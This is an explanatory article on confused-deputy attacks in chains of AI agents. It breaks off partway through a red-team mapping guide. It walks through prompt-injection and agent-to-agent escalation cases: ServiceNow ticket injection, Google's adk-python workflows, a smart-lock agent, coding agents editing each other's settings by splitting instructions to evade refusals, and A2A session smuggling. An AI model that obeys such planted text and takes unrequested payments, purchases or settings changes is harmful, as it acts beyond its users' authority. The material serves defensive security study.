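# Confused-deputy attacks and transitive trust in chains of AI agents

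## What a confused deputy is and how AI agents pass authority along

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to do something its requester had no right to do. The term originated in operating-system security in 1988. It has come back into use with AI agents, which are language models that plan and act through software tools, using credentials that an operator or a user supplies.

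Agents increasingly hand tasks to other agents with different permissions. Suppose one agent can read email and another can make payments. If the payments agent acts on whatever the email agent sends it, and no software checks whether the person who started the task was entitled to a payment, a stranger can use some of the payments agent's powers by sending an email. Similar attacks have already worked against commercial products.

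A task's delegation chain is the sequence of user, agents and tools it passes through, and each handover is a hop. Trust along the chain is often transitive, meaning that agent A accepts requests from C only because A trusts B and B trusts C, although nobody decided that A should trust C.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the original story, which its author, Norm Hardy, calls nearly true. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler in a system directory called SYSX and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

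The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One user learned the file's name and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested write access. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

No component malfunctioned. The user had permission to run the compiler, and the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, but nobody had checked whether the user had permission to write to BILL.

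Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject output files in other directories, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject anything in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could reject BILL, but then someone would have to revise the compiler for each new sensitive file. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers granted the licence, a change made outside that code.

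Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler state, for each operation, whether it was using its own authority or the user's. This would have protected the billing file. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, some of the authority had nothing to do with files, and the changes spread through the system. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for when a program may open a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The underlying problem, on this account, was that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not specify which one to use for a particular write.

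### Ambient authority, access lists and capabilities

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone on the right list. A program on a Unix system opens a file by naming it, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which account the program runs under. Ambient authority therefore applies to every request a program makes, no matter who the request is for.

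Most systems record permissions in access control lists, where each file or other resource has a list of who may do what with it. The main alternative is the capability, an unforgeable reference that lets the program holding it use one resource in stated ways. Textbooks often present the two as views of a single table with a row for each person or program and a column for each resource. An access control list is a column, and a program's set of capabilities is a row.

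Miller and colleagues think this equivalence is a myth, and their argument applies directly to the compiler. An access list records who may use a resource. A program that needs the resource must refer to it separately, normally by a name such as BILL, which anyone can type and which carries no rights. So a program can receive the name from one party and use its own rights to access the resource, even if its programmer never intended to combine the two.

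A capability removes the gap between a reference and the right to use it by combining the two. A user who wants debugging output must give the compiler a capability to the output file, which a user who cannot write to BILL does not have. The compiler uses a separate capability to write statistics to STAT, so it doesn't need to handle file names or check them. Hardy later built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle and reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists. This comparison is a designer's report on a product of Hardy's own company, but the argument about BILL does not depend on it.

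The idea doesn't always carry over directly to agents, because many modern credentials are strings that a program stores and presents when needed. If a program holds several credentials and uses whichever one works for the resource a requester names, then naming a resource is again separate from having the authority to use it, even if each credential is narrow in scope and unforgeable.

### A definition in four conditions

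Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the problem formally. A privilege *p* is a pair: an operation and the resource it applies to, such as (write, BILL). A confused deputy occurs when there is a user *U* and a deputy *D* such that:

1. *U* does not hold *p*;
2. *D* does hold *p*;
3. *U* sends *D* a request;
4. *D* exercises *p* as a consequence of that request.

Read literally, these four conditions are too broad. The compiler's harmless write to STAT also meets them, since the user could not write to STAT, the compiler could, and running the compiler triggered the write. A payment gateway meets them every time it works properly, because customers cannot move money inside the banking network themselves and the gateway moves it at their request.

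Gallo therefore also asks whether the request picked the target, and whether the requester was entitled to *cause* the result, even if unable to perform it directly. The compiler chooses to write to STAT for its own housekeeping, so the user's request did not pick that target. The gateway's customer is entitled to cause the payment. The user who named BILL picked the target and had no right to cause the write. Whether the requester was "entitled to cause" the result matters a great deal for agents, because people use them largely to do things they would not or could not do themselves.

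The same paper gives a short proof of why ordinary permission checks miss the problem. A check that looks only at whether *D* holds *p* gets the same input whether or not the request that caused *D* to exercise *p* was entitled to it, so it must return the same answer in both cases. To distinguish them, a check has to use some information about where the request came from. This is nearly true by definition, but it shows that authenticating *D* more carefully can't solve the problem.

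### Agents, tools and the protocols between them

In a system with several agents, the orchestrator takes the user's request, breaks it into parts and decides which tools and other agents to use. A sub-agent is a specialised agent that the orchestrator calls. A tool is any function outside the model that reads or changes something, such as a database query or a bank transfer. These definitions roughly follow *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources.

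The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A server publishes a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. The model produces a call with arguments, the server executes it, and the result goes back into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before deciding what to do next. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent pass a task to another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, the protocol's designers originally had in mind a single application talking to a server process on the same machine. The question of whose authority a call uses hardly comes up with one user on one machine, but it arises constantly once the tools are in other companies' systems and the caller is working for another agent.

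Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text in some material and follows it as an instruction. This can happen because a model receives instructions and data as text in the same channel. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes an agent a worse deputy than Hardy's compiler. The compiler's behaviour followed from its source code, and the dangerous file name came from the user. An agent generates its tool arguments through a random process that depends on everything in its context, including whatever an outsider managed to put there. A thousand tests can bound how often such a deputy errs but cannot show that it never will. Surapani and colleagues point out that training lowers the rate at which models propose unauthorised actions, so the argument is against relying on the model alone.

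Baig and colleagues also tested agents with a tool that takes a customer identifier as an argument and correctly checks it against the caller's permissions. In 41 trials with a plausible pretext for reading another customer's data, agents attempted the read 26 times. All 26 requests passed the check and were served, because the caller's credential covered those other customers.

Confused-deputy attacks are harder to catch when one agent hands a task to another. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of the software around models, describes how text that entered through a tool can reach a sub-agent as if the user had written it. The paper calls this privilege escalation, since models give users' instructions more weight than tool output. The receiving model is likely to accept the text because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, developers generally do not train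 models to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the typical result, in which a low-privilege agent under an attacker's control forges a message and a higher-privilege agent accepts it as legitimate.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives a small demonstration of the same pattern. A household system has a smart-lock agent that can unlock doors, and its owner installs a third-party search agent that can only search the web. The search agent contains hidden instructions to ask the lock agent to unlock the door. The researchers found that even a search agent without hidden instructions would pass on the request after reading it in a search result.

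### Where the second agent gets its authority

When an orchestrator calls a sub-agent, the sub-agent needs authority to act. It can get that authority in three main ways, each of which leaves a different vulnerability.

The simplest way for an orchestrator to pass authority to a sub-agent is to hand over its own credential unchanged. This is usually a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. The sub-agent can then do everything the token allows, so an agent whose job is to summarise a document may also be able to delete it. If the token is the user's, the user's own limits still apply, but the service that receives it cannot tell whether it came from the user, the orchestrator, the sub-agent or a thief. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires servers to check the intended audience of the tokens they receive. It also warns that if a server forwards a token unmodified,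 the next service may wrongly assume that somebody upstream has validated it. Each hop can narrow the token's permissions, but only if someone builds that step.

Alternatively, the second agent runs with the privileges of the user who started the session. Here no credential needs to travel between agents, because the runtime (the software that hosts the agents and executes their tool calls) treats every action in the session as the user's. A request that exceeds the user's rights fails. Everything within those rights is open to any text that reaches any agent in the session. Baig and colleagues write this down for a service that holds many customers' data. If *E*(*p*) is the set of customers whose data person *p* may see, then one successful injection can reach

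Reachable(*p*) = the union of Rows(*t*) over every *t* in *E*(*p*),

where Rows(*t*) is all the data of customer *t*. In the hotel system they study, most people can see very few properties, but a portfolio operator can see many. An injected instruction that arrives while that operator is working on one hotel can reach all of them. Hardy had already noticed this hole in 1988. A user who runs a program hands over all of the user's own authority to it, which is how Trojan horses work, and Hardy called that the companion problem to the confused deputy.

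The remaining option is a standing identity, an account that belongs to the agent and stays the same whoever is asking. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service token that represents the agent runtime and never a user. The compiler's licence worked the same way. The service at the far end authenticates the agent correctly but receives no information about the person behind the request, so a user can obtain forbidden data by asking the agent for it. The damage also grows with the authority the operator granted in advance. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists a sub-agent with over-broad authority as a separate threat, since a compromise then reaches well beyond the sub-agent's task. Still, Gallo considers it impractical to ban standing identities, because services have legitimate work of their own to do.

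Real agents often hold authority from several sources at once, such as a service account, a user's token and permissions tied to particular tools. Hardy's compiler had authority from two sources and could not keep them separate.

The runtime may not keep track of a user's authority either. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced the code of four open-source runtimes in the OpenClaw family. OpenClaw connects agents to chat channels and tools. None of the four runtimes gave the model a stable user identifier or a list of what the user may do. The researchers also found no check relating a tool call to the user's permissions or to the source of the text that caused it. IronClaw kept a user identifier internally but dropped it before the prompt reached the model. OpenClaw's maintainers regard this as a design choice, since their security policy covers only a personal assistant with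 one trusted operator. That design is reasonable for a personal assistant but unsuitable for an office.

### Two variants of the attack

Writers on agent security use "confused deputy" for two different failures, and a defence that stops one may do nothing about the other.

In the unentitled-user variant, the original user (the person whose request started the chain) has no right to the result. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the HR database, but the agent has access for administrative work and runs the query. The request does come from the employee, and nobody has tampered with anything. Software can catch the error by checking the employee's permissions, provided the employee's identity is still available when the query runs.

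In the content-author variant, the user has the right to take the action, but someone else, the content author, prompted it by writing text that an agent read along the way, such as an email, a support ticket or a code comment. Every check of the user's permissions therefore succeeds. To detect this variant, software needs provenance, a record of where the content that led to the action came from.

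Siu, He and colleagues would class this as indirect prompt injection, not as a confused deputy. Their definition requires that the instruction come from an unauthenticated source and that the action not serve the user's task. They include the second requirement because agents often have good reason to follow instructions from unauthenticated sources, such as the oven temperature on a recipe website. Surapani and colleagues instead treat prompt injection as a form of confused deputy, in which untrusted content takes on the user's authority. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term more narrowly, for an attack on proxy servers that lets a malicious program obtain an authorisation code without the user's consent.

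Gallo's four conditions can cover both variants, depending on who *U* is. If *U* is the original user, the content-author variant fails the first condition, because the user holds the privilege. If *U* is the content author, all four conditions hold. One can also keep the user as *U* and count only the authority the user selected for this task, as Gallo's fuller model does. A user who asks for a summary has not selected the authority to make payments or delete anything. I think most designers would agree that this reading is more useful, but it requires someone to turn a loose request in English into a list of permissions.

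The *SudoBench* experiments suggest that the two variants are separate problems. Siu and colleagues built 135 pairs of scenarios for the benchmark. The scenarios in each pair differ by one fact, so the agent should act in one and refuse in the other, and a model passes only if it gets both right. Telling models what the user was allowed to do raised the pass rate on unentitled-user pairs from 4.9% to 51.8%. Labelling each document with its author, and with whether the runtime had verified that author, raised the pass rate on content-author pairs from 6.2% to 49.6% but had no significant effect on unentitled-user pairs. The runs date from April and May 2026, and newer models may well score higher. The two variants should still be separate problems for those models, because the right answer in each depends on a different fact.

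### An invoice with an instruction in it

Suppose a company lets a user approve payments of up to 10,000 euros. It runs an orchestrator, a mail agent that can only read the inbox, and a payments agent that can send money.

1. The user asks the orchestrator to summarise this week's invoices, and asks for nothing else.
2. The orchestrator tells the mail agent to collect them.
3. One invoice, from an outside sender, contains a line telling the reader's assistant to pay 4,800 euros to a given account.
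4. The mail agent reports the payment to the orchestrator as an outstanding action.
5. The orchestrator takes it to be part of the job and sends a request to the payments agent.
6. The payments agent pays.

Surapani and colleagues describe almost the same sequence, in which the orchestrator itself reads the message and calls a finance sub-agent without specifying that the task was read-only.

Several checks pass. The user has logged in, the mail agent is allowed to read the inbox, the payments agent accepts requests from the orchestrator, the bank recognises the payments agent, and the amount is under the user's limit. But no software checks whether the request for a summary included permission to pay, or whether the sender of the invoice was authorized to order a payment. The payments agent trusts the orchestrator and the orchestrator trusts the mail agent, so a stranger's text reaches the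 payments agent looking like an instruction from the user.

This is the content-author variant. For the unentitled-user variant, leave out the invoice and let the user simply ask for a payment of 12,000 euros. The outcome then depends on where the payments agent gets its authority, assuming that the payment system enforces the limit of whichever account it sees:

| Source of the payments agent's authority | User asks for 12,000 euros | Invoice text asks for 4,800 euros |
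|---|---|---|
| User's token, passed down unchanged | Refused | Paid |
| Privileges of the user who started the session | Refused | Paid |
| Standing identity with a higher limit | Paid | Paid |

A company could fix the case in the bottom-left cell by having the payments agent's software check each transfer against the user's limit. The 4,800 euros would still go out, since the user is allowed to spend that much.

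## Recorded attacks in which one agent recruited a more privileged one

Security researchers have carried out attacks much like the one in the invoice example. Their targets include a commercial help-desk platform, the configuration of one of Google's code repositories, and several tools for developers and researchers. In each attack, someone with few rights placed text where one agent would read it, and a second agent with more useful rights acted on it. None of the researchers reported a victim, so their work is evidence of what an attacker could have done on particular systems, but not of how often such attacks happen.

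### A support ticket in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. Its AI features, sold as Now Assist, include agents that read and update the records behind those services. In November 2025 AppOmni, which secures business software, published an attack on Now Assist devised by Aaron Costello, then its head of security research.

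Costello set up a user who could create tickets but not read other people's. This user opened a ticket and wrote in its description that any agent reading it must first copy in the description of another ticket, which the user had no permission to open. The user added that an agent unable to do this could look for other agents that could.

An administrator then used a built-in agent that summarises incidents to categorise them, and this agent read the planted text. Its job was to read tickets, not to edit them, so the platform looked for an agent that could edit them and found the record-management agent, which is also built in and can read, create and update task records. The second agent read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could see them.

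Costello had placed both agents in a chat channel that only the administrator could use. The attacker could not address either agent directly, but the attack did not require it.

Both agents worked with the administrator's privileges because Now Assist agents run by default as the user who started the interaction. ServiceNow's access rules had correctly stopped the attacker from opening the restricted ticket, and they correctly let the record-management agent open it for the administrator. But no software checked whether the person who wrote the instruction was allowed to read that ticket, so this attack is the content-author variant.

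In other tests, more elaborate text led the agents to give the attacker's account the administrator role. This is worse than one leaked ticket because the attacker can then act as an administrator without a deputy. On systems that could send email, Costello also got agents to send record contents to an outside address.

Three default settings made the recruitment possible:

1. The language model behind the agents supported "agent discovery", the feature that lets one agent find another. Both of the models that customers could choose from supported it.
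2. Agents that a customer deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and members of a team could call each other.
3. Publishing an agent marked it as discoverable.

A customer who published two agents to one channel also connected them as a team, perhaps without noticing. Whenever a task needed an agent, a background component that ServiceNow calls the Orchestrator searched the team for the most suitable one. An agent that read strangers' tickets could therefore reach an agent that rewrote records without anyone having decided to allow it.

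The attack also required the agents' tools to run without asking the administrator to confirm each action. It worked even though ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout Costello's tests.

### ServiceNow's reply

When AppOmni reported the attack, ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation to explain the settings. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports that the company confirmed these were deliberate design choices. Costello told The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming precisely because "it isn't a bug in the AI".

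ServiceNow responded differently to a flaw AppOmni found in October 2025 that let people who had not logged in impersonate legitimate users. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and ServiceNow patched most of the systems it hosts that month. The impersonation flaw broke an existing ServiceNow rule that people must prove who they are. The ticket attack broke no such rule, because ServiceNow's rules allowed the administrator to do everything the attack involved.

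ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* say that patches to the Zurich version have since let customers restrict who can discover and trigger an agent, and limit which of a user's roles it can take on. However, ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, says agents still run as the invoking user by default. It also explains that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, an agent's access list determines who can start the agent, not what the agent can do afterwards. Such a list would not have affected Costello's attack, because an administrator was on it. Limiting roles could have made the record-management agent less powerful, but the person building the agent has to choose the limits.

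ServiceNow also now blocks access to any agent without an explicit access list. The block is automatic only on newly activated systems, and customers who upgrade an existing system have to opt in.

A customer can instead run an agent under its own fixed account. ServiceNow recommends this when an agent needs privileges that the person invoking it may lack, and notes that the task will then succeed whether or not the person has them. This standing identity also exposes the customer to the unentitled-user variant, because the list of people allowed to start the agent becomes the only control on who can get its results.

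### A pull request in Google's adk-python repository

Google keeps the Python version of its Agent Development Kit in a public GitHub repository called adk-python. Anyone can propose a code change there by opening a pull request, or report a problem by opening an issue. Google used agents to help with both. The agents ran inside workflows, scripts that GitHub starts automatically when a chosen event occurs, such as a new comment.

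*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two ways for an outsider to make one of these agents start another. Lisichkin's employer, the security company Pillar Security, reported the first to Google on 2 June 2026 and the second on 5 June, and published both in August.

On the first path, the attacker writes the description of a pull request, and a triage agent reads it. The agent has only three tools, which let it fetch the details of a pull request, add a label and post a comment. An attacker who took it over completely could do little more than make it post odd public comments.

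The attacker wanted to reach a different agent, built on Google's Gemini model and reserved for the project's own people. When a comment began by addressing this agent and the commenter had the required status in the repository, a dispatch workflow started the agent and passed it the rest of the comment as instructions.

The triage agent had that standing because Google had connected it to adk-bot, an ordinary user account with collaborator rank, and had created a long-lived access token for the account. If the triage agent posted a comment addressed to the Gemini agent, the dispatch workflow would treat it as a collaborator's request for help. The workflow checked who had posted the comment but could not check who had composed it.

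A similar dispatch file in Flutter, another Google project, checks whether a comment's sender is a user account, whether the text begins by addressing the Gemini agent, and whether the author is an owner, member or collaborator. An agent that posts under a bot account fails the first check. If adk-python's gate had the same form, running the triage agent under a user account let it pass the only check that could have distinguished it from a person.

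The collaborator account's credentials got the request through the gate, and the Gemini workflow then ran with its own temporary token, which could edit issues and pull requests but not change the code.

Lisichkin tried the attack in a replica of the repository. At first the triage agent ignored the planted instructions, because its own instructions were to check pull requests against the project's contribution guidelines. Lisichkin then used those guidelines to write a compliant pull request, which described posting the comment to the Gemini agent as a routine step in triaging that part of the code. This time the triage agent posted the comment.

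The Gemini agent replied with a list of its tools, as the planted text had requested. The list included a tool for running commands on the host machine, which Lisichkin had assumed the agent lacked. Google's configuration did not restrict the agent's built-in tools, so an attacker could use the agent to run commands and read the temporary token.

Permission to edit issues and pull requests was enough to forge the record of a code review. Lisichkin's scenario uses two pull requests. The attacker hides malicious code in the first and waits for a collaborator to comment on it. The second contains the planted text, which leads the agent that reads it to act on the first. The agent rewrites the collaborator's comment to look like a request for an automated review, posts a favourable review under GitHub's own bot account, changes the labels and cancels the request for a human reviewer. A maintainer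 would then see what looked like a finished review, but would still have had to merge the change, which is partly why Google paid no reward.

The adk-python attack doesn't fit either variant of the confused deputy neatly. In the ServiceNow attack, an administrator started the task and a stranger wrote the text. In adk-python, the same person did both, because opening the pull request started the whole chain. That person had no right to start the Gemini agent, and the dispatch workflow would have rejected a direct request from them.

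### The second path, through an issue

Over the weekend after Lisichkin found the first path, Google added two more workflows to adk-python. Both used Antigravity, Google's software for building coding agents. The first ran whenever an outsider opened or updated an issue, and it posted an analysis as a comment from adk-bot. The second ran when a trusted person commented on an issue with a particular command, and it wrote code to fix the issue and opened a pull request.

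The attacker writes an issue containing an instruction to post the fix command as a comment. The analysis agent reads the issue and follows the instruction. Because the comment comes from adk-bot, a collaborator, it passes the gate and starts the fix agent.

On the first path, the triage agent had to repeat the attacker's instructions in its own comment, but here the analysis agent only has to post a short, fixed command. The fix agent then fetches the issue, including the title, the body and every comment, so it reads the attacker's text directly. Someone inspecting the messages between the two agents would see only a legitimate command.

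Google had restricted the fix agent with a filter that blocked special characters and allowed only commands that began with Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, or with GitHub's command-line tool. But Git can launch other programs, and the filter did not check files the agent wrote, so the agent could write a script and have Git run it. According to Lisichkin, this let someone run any command on the machine that hosted the workflow just by opening an issue.

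An attacker could steal three credentials from that machine: adk-bot's long-lived token, a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud account. Lisichkin could not establish whether an attacker could have used adk-bot's token to change the main code directly, because outsiders cannot see the token's scope. The workflow declared a permission to write code, but that applied only to a temporary token that the workflow did not use. Google later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, within a project used only for managing GitHub. It also said there was an internal import and review step between the public repository and its own codebase.

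Google had removed both workflows by 2 July and confirmed a fix on 21 July.

### What happened on the live repository

Lisichkin ran the first chain on a replica rather than against Google, using test accounts in place of adk-bot and the maintainers. The real repository's public record shows most of the chain's links separately. GitHub displayed adk-bot's collaborator status beside its comments. Another researcher had already got the live triage agent to post a marker phrase in response to planted text. On another pull request, GitHub's bot account recorded an approval after a real collaborator called the Gemini reviewer.

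Lisichkin recorded a video of the second path, from a planted instruction in an issue to the stolen token's arrival at an outside server, but did not state which repository it shows. Pillar also sent Google a log of other people's attempts to plant instructions in the repository. So outsiders were already probing the live agents, though nothing suggests that any of them managed to start a privileged workflow.

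A replica is good evidence about the gates, since the workflow files were public and the gates are deterministic. It is weaker evidence about the model, because Lisichkin does not report how many attempts on the triage agent failed before one succeeded, or how often the attack would succeed if repeated.

Pillar calls this the first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a production system. However, AppOmni had published the ServiceNow attack about nine months earlier, and it targeted a commercial product, using its bundled agents and default settings. Pillar's claim has some support, because Costello created the users, tickets and channel for the ServiceNow test, whereas Lisichkin found the path in a configuration that Google had built and was using for its own work. The adk-python case therefore shows that a capable engineering organisation was exposed, whereas a weakness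 in default settings shows only that customers may be.

Neither team attacked a live target from end to end. The AI Agent Index, a database of commercial agents hosted at MIT, lists AppOmni's finding as risk research, not as an incident report, and the same label would suit Pillar's. The evidence supports the more modest wording of Lisichkin's *I'll just call you*, a poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, which describes "one of the first documented" agent-to-agent paths towards a software supply-chain compromise.

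### A search agent and a front door

If the victim will install the attacker's agent, as in the smart-lock demonstration described earlier, the attacker doesn't need to plant text in a ticket or an issue. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* reports that January 2026 test, which used AIOS-AutoGen, a system where people install agents much as they install phone apps and every agent receives every message.

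The search agent's developer hid the instructions in its system prompt, the standing text a developer gives a model, which the person installing the agent does not see. Whenever the homeowner ran a search, the search agent broadcast a request to unlock the front door, and the lock agent complied.

The lock agent had the authority to use the lock tool, no matter who asked. A check on tool permissions would not have detected the attack, because the search agent had no access to the lock and never tried to use it. The attack opened a door, making it the only one of these demonstrations with a physical result, though in an experimental set-up.

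The attack also worked on the standard version of AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents send messages to particular recipients, so broadcasting helps the attacker but isn't essential. The paper concludes that this weakness is "pervasive" across leading multi-agent systems. Three systems are limited evidence for that claim, especially since two share the AIOS platform and two share AutoGen. The demonstrations are also single cases without success rates, so they establish that the attack can work but not how reliably.

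The paper's definition of privilege escalation is more useful. It covers any action, including a message between agents, outside the minimum that the user's request requires. By this definition, the search agent's broadcast was already privilege escalation, before the lock agent did anything. SEAgent, the paper's proposed defence, therefore tracks messages as well as tool calls. The paper acknowledges that the definition is hard to apply because nobody usually knows the minimum set of actions in advance.

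### Coding agents that rewrite each other's settings

Two agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. Many programmers run more than one coding agent on the same project, for example to have one review the other's work. These agents keep their settings in files, often in the project folder, and they can write files as part of their work.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed that planted text could make a coding agent remove its own restrictions by changing its settings. Vendors responded by preventing agents from editing their own settings without permission. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, notes that the restrictions can be removed again once a second agent is present. Rehberger's post of the same title, published on Embrace The Red in September 2025, demonstrates this with GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's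 Claude Code.

The attacker writes instructions into text that Copilot will read. Copilot follows them and adds an entry to the file that lists Claude Code's tool servers. The next time the developer uses Claude Code, it loads the file and runs the attacker's program on the developer's machine. Claude Code can then change Copilot's settings.

Both agents act for the developer, who is entitled to edit the settings of either. Copilot had permission to write files in the project, and Claude Code treated the contents of its settings file as what the developer wanted. No software checked whether the developer had asked for the change. Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough to need an immediate fix.

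The delay makes this attack hard to trace. Hours or days may pass before the developer starts Claude Code for an unrelated task and it runs the attacker's program. A log of that task would contain the developer's request and a program in Claude Code's settings, but no sign of Copilot or the text it had read.

Six months later, *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) applied the same idea to Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Kaplan did this before learning of Rehberger's work. By then both agents generally refused to weaken their own settings when asked directly, but each would still weaken the other's.

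Kaplan's first attempt put both instructions, one for each agent, in a single file, and the agents recognised the plan and refused. Kaplan then divided the text between the two instruction files that the agents read at the start of a session. Each agent now saw only a request to create a settings file for some other program, and both complied. An agent that judges requests by whether they look malicious has to see enough of the plan to recognise it, and in a system of several agents an attacker can often prevent every agent from seeing that much.

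Codex's sandbox, which limits the files a program can change, did not help either. It kept Codex's own settings read-only but left the rest of the project writable, including Claude Code's settings. These results are for the March 2026 versions, and either company may have changed its agent's behaviour since. The general problem would remain for any pair of agents where one can write the files that control the other.

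Some attacks spread between agents without confusing any of them. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company Varonis found in Google's platform for building chatbots. Someone with basic permissions could insert malicious code into one chatbot's scripts. All the chatbots in a project ran their scripts in one shared environment, which had excessive privileges. Any chatbot could overwrite files there, so one compromised chatbot could control the rest. Google fixed this between April and June 2026. The result resembles Rehberger's, but here the attacker's code could take over the other chatbots without any model accepting a request. Separating the environments solves that problem, whereas two coding agents share a project folder because the developer wants them to work on the same files.

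### Instructions smuggled into a session

In the attacks described so far, the more privileged agent comes later in the chain. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attack can also go from a later agent to an earlier one, using a technique it calls agent session smuggling.

In the demonstration, a financial assistant could see a user's investments and buy shares, and a research assistant supplied market news. The two communicated through Agent2Agent, and the attacker controlled the research assistant. When the user asked for a briefing on AI companies, the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant. Before answering, the research assistant sent its own requests in the same session. The financial assistant treated these as part of getting the briefing and carried them out.

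Here the attacker's agent wrote the text and could adapt it to each reply. In the first test, the research assistant asked harmless-looking clarifying questions. The financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its system instructions, the list of its tools and their technical descriptions, and its entire conversation with the user, which had begun with a look at the user's portfolio. In the second test, the research assistant used knowledge of those tools to get the financial assistant to buy 10 shares that the user had not asked for.

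The financial assistant used its own buying tool on the user's behalf, so the trade came from the agent that normally made the user's trades. The session was also genuine, because the financial assistant had opened it to ask for news. But the session let the research assistant send requests as well as answers, and no software compared those requests with what the user wanted. Most users would have noticed nothing, because an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the finished briefing. Unit 42 could see the intermediate messages because it was using a developer's interface.

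Unit 42 stresses that any protocol that keeps earlier messages in a conversation could carry the same attack, and that the fault is not in Agent2Agent. Unit 42 had not seen anyone use the technique outside its own tests. The attacker first has to get the victim's agent to connect to a malicious one. This is much less likely where a single organisation runs every agent, but Agent2Agent is meant to connect agents that belong to different organisations. Checking a remote agent's identity would expose an impostor, but not a genuine partner that someone had taken over.

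### The cases by source of authority and missing check

ServiceNow's agents acted with the authority of the person using them, while adk-bot and the lock agent had their own authority. Each case lacked a check on either whose words caused the action or whether the user's task called for it.

| Case | Source of the authority | Missing check | Where researchers showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow ticket | Privileges of the administrator who started the session | Could the ticket's author read the restricted ticket? | Commercial product, with the researcher's own users and tickets |
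| adk-python, pull request | adk-bot's collaborator account at the gate, then the Gemini workflow's temporary token | Did someone with the right to start the Gemini agent write the request? | Replica; most links separately visible on the live repository |
| adk-python, issue | adk-bot's account at the gate, then its long-lived token and the cloud keys on the machine | Did a trusted person decide to start the fix? | Video of the full chain, location not stated |
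| Smart lock | The lock agent's standing access to the unlocking tool | Did the homeowner ask to open the door? | AIOS-AutoGen, AutoGen and AIOS-MetaGPT |
| Coding agents' settings | The developer's own account, which both agents use | Did the developer approve the change to the other agent's settings? | Copilot with Claude Code; Claude Code with Codex |
| Session smuggling | The financial assistant's buying tool, used on the user's behalf | Did the user's request for news call for a purchase? | Two assistants built for the test |

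## How testers map delegation paths and prove an escalation

Most of the recorded attacks followed a route between two agents that nobody had meant to create. An organisation can search its own systems for such routes before an outsider does. The search has six steps:

1. List the agents, their tools and credentials, and every input that outsiders can write to.
2. Draw a graph of how each agent can influence the others.
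3. Mark which check, if any, software makes on each connection.
4. Search the graph for actions that an outsider's text could cause but the outsider could not perform directly.
5. Test those paths, with a script in place of the model and with the model itself.
6. Record evidence that the outsider's text caused the action.

### The inventory

*AI security testing*, a guide from the AI Exchange of the software-security nonprofit OWASP, tells testers to begin by listing every agent, orchestrator, tool and data source, and every surface where outside text can enter. Those surfaces include user messages, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents. Outsiders can often write to more of them than an operator expects. The guide's examples include wiki edits, shared-drive uploads, ticket comments and web pages that a crawler collects.

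For each credential, testers need to know which account it represents, what that account may do, how long the credential lasts, and which other systems give the account special treatment. Checking for special treatment would have exposed the problem in adk-python, where another workflow trusted the triage agent's account.

Testers should find out what a credential permits by trying it, because the documentation may be wrong. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes a hacking exercise that the security company built around a customer-support agent. The testers opened an ordinary customer account and found four internal services they could reach and the range of ticket numbers in use. The account should have been able to write only to its own tickets, but it could also add notes to other customers' tickets. The testers could plant instructions there that the agent would later read while working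 for someone else. An inventory based on the intended permissions would have listed each ticket as writable by only one customer.

### Three kinds of edge

In the graph, each agent, tool or data store is a node. An edge, drawn as an arrow, runs from one node to another wherever the first can change what the second does. Edges between agents come in three kinds:

- **Direct call.** One agent sends a request to another, as when the orchestrator in the invoice example tells the payments agent to pay.
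- **Event.** One agent changes something, and the change starts another agent. The trigger may be a comment, a label or a new ticket. Both adk-python attacks used comments.
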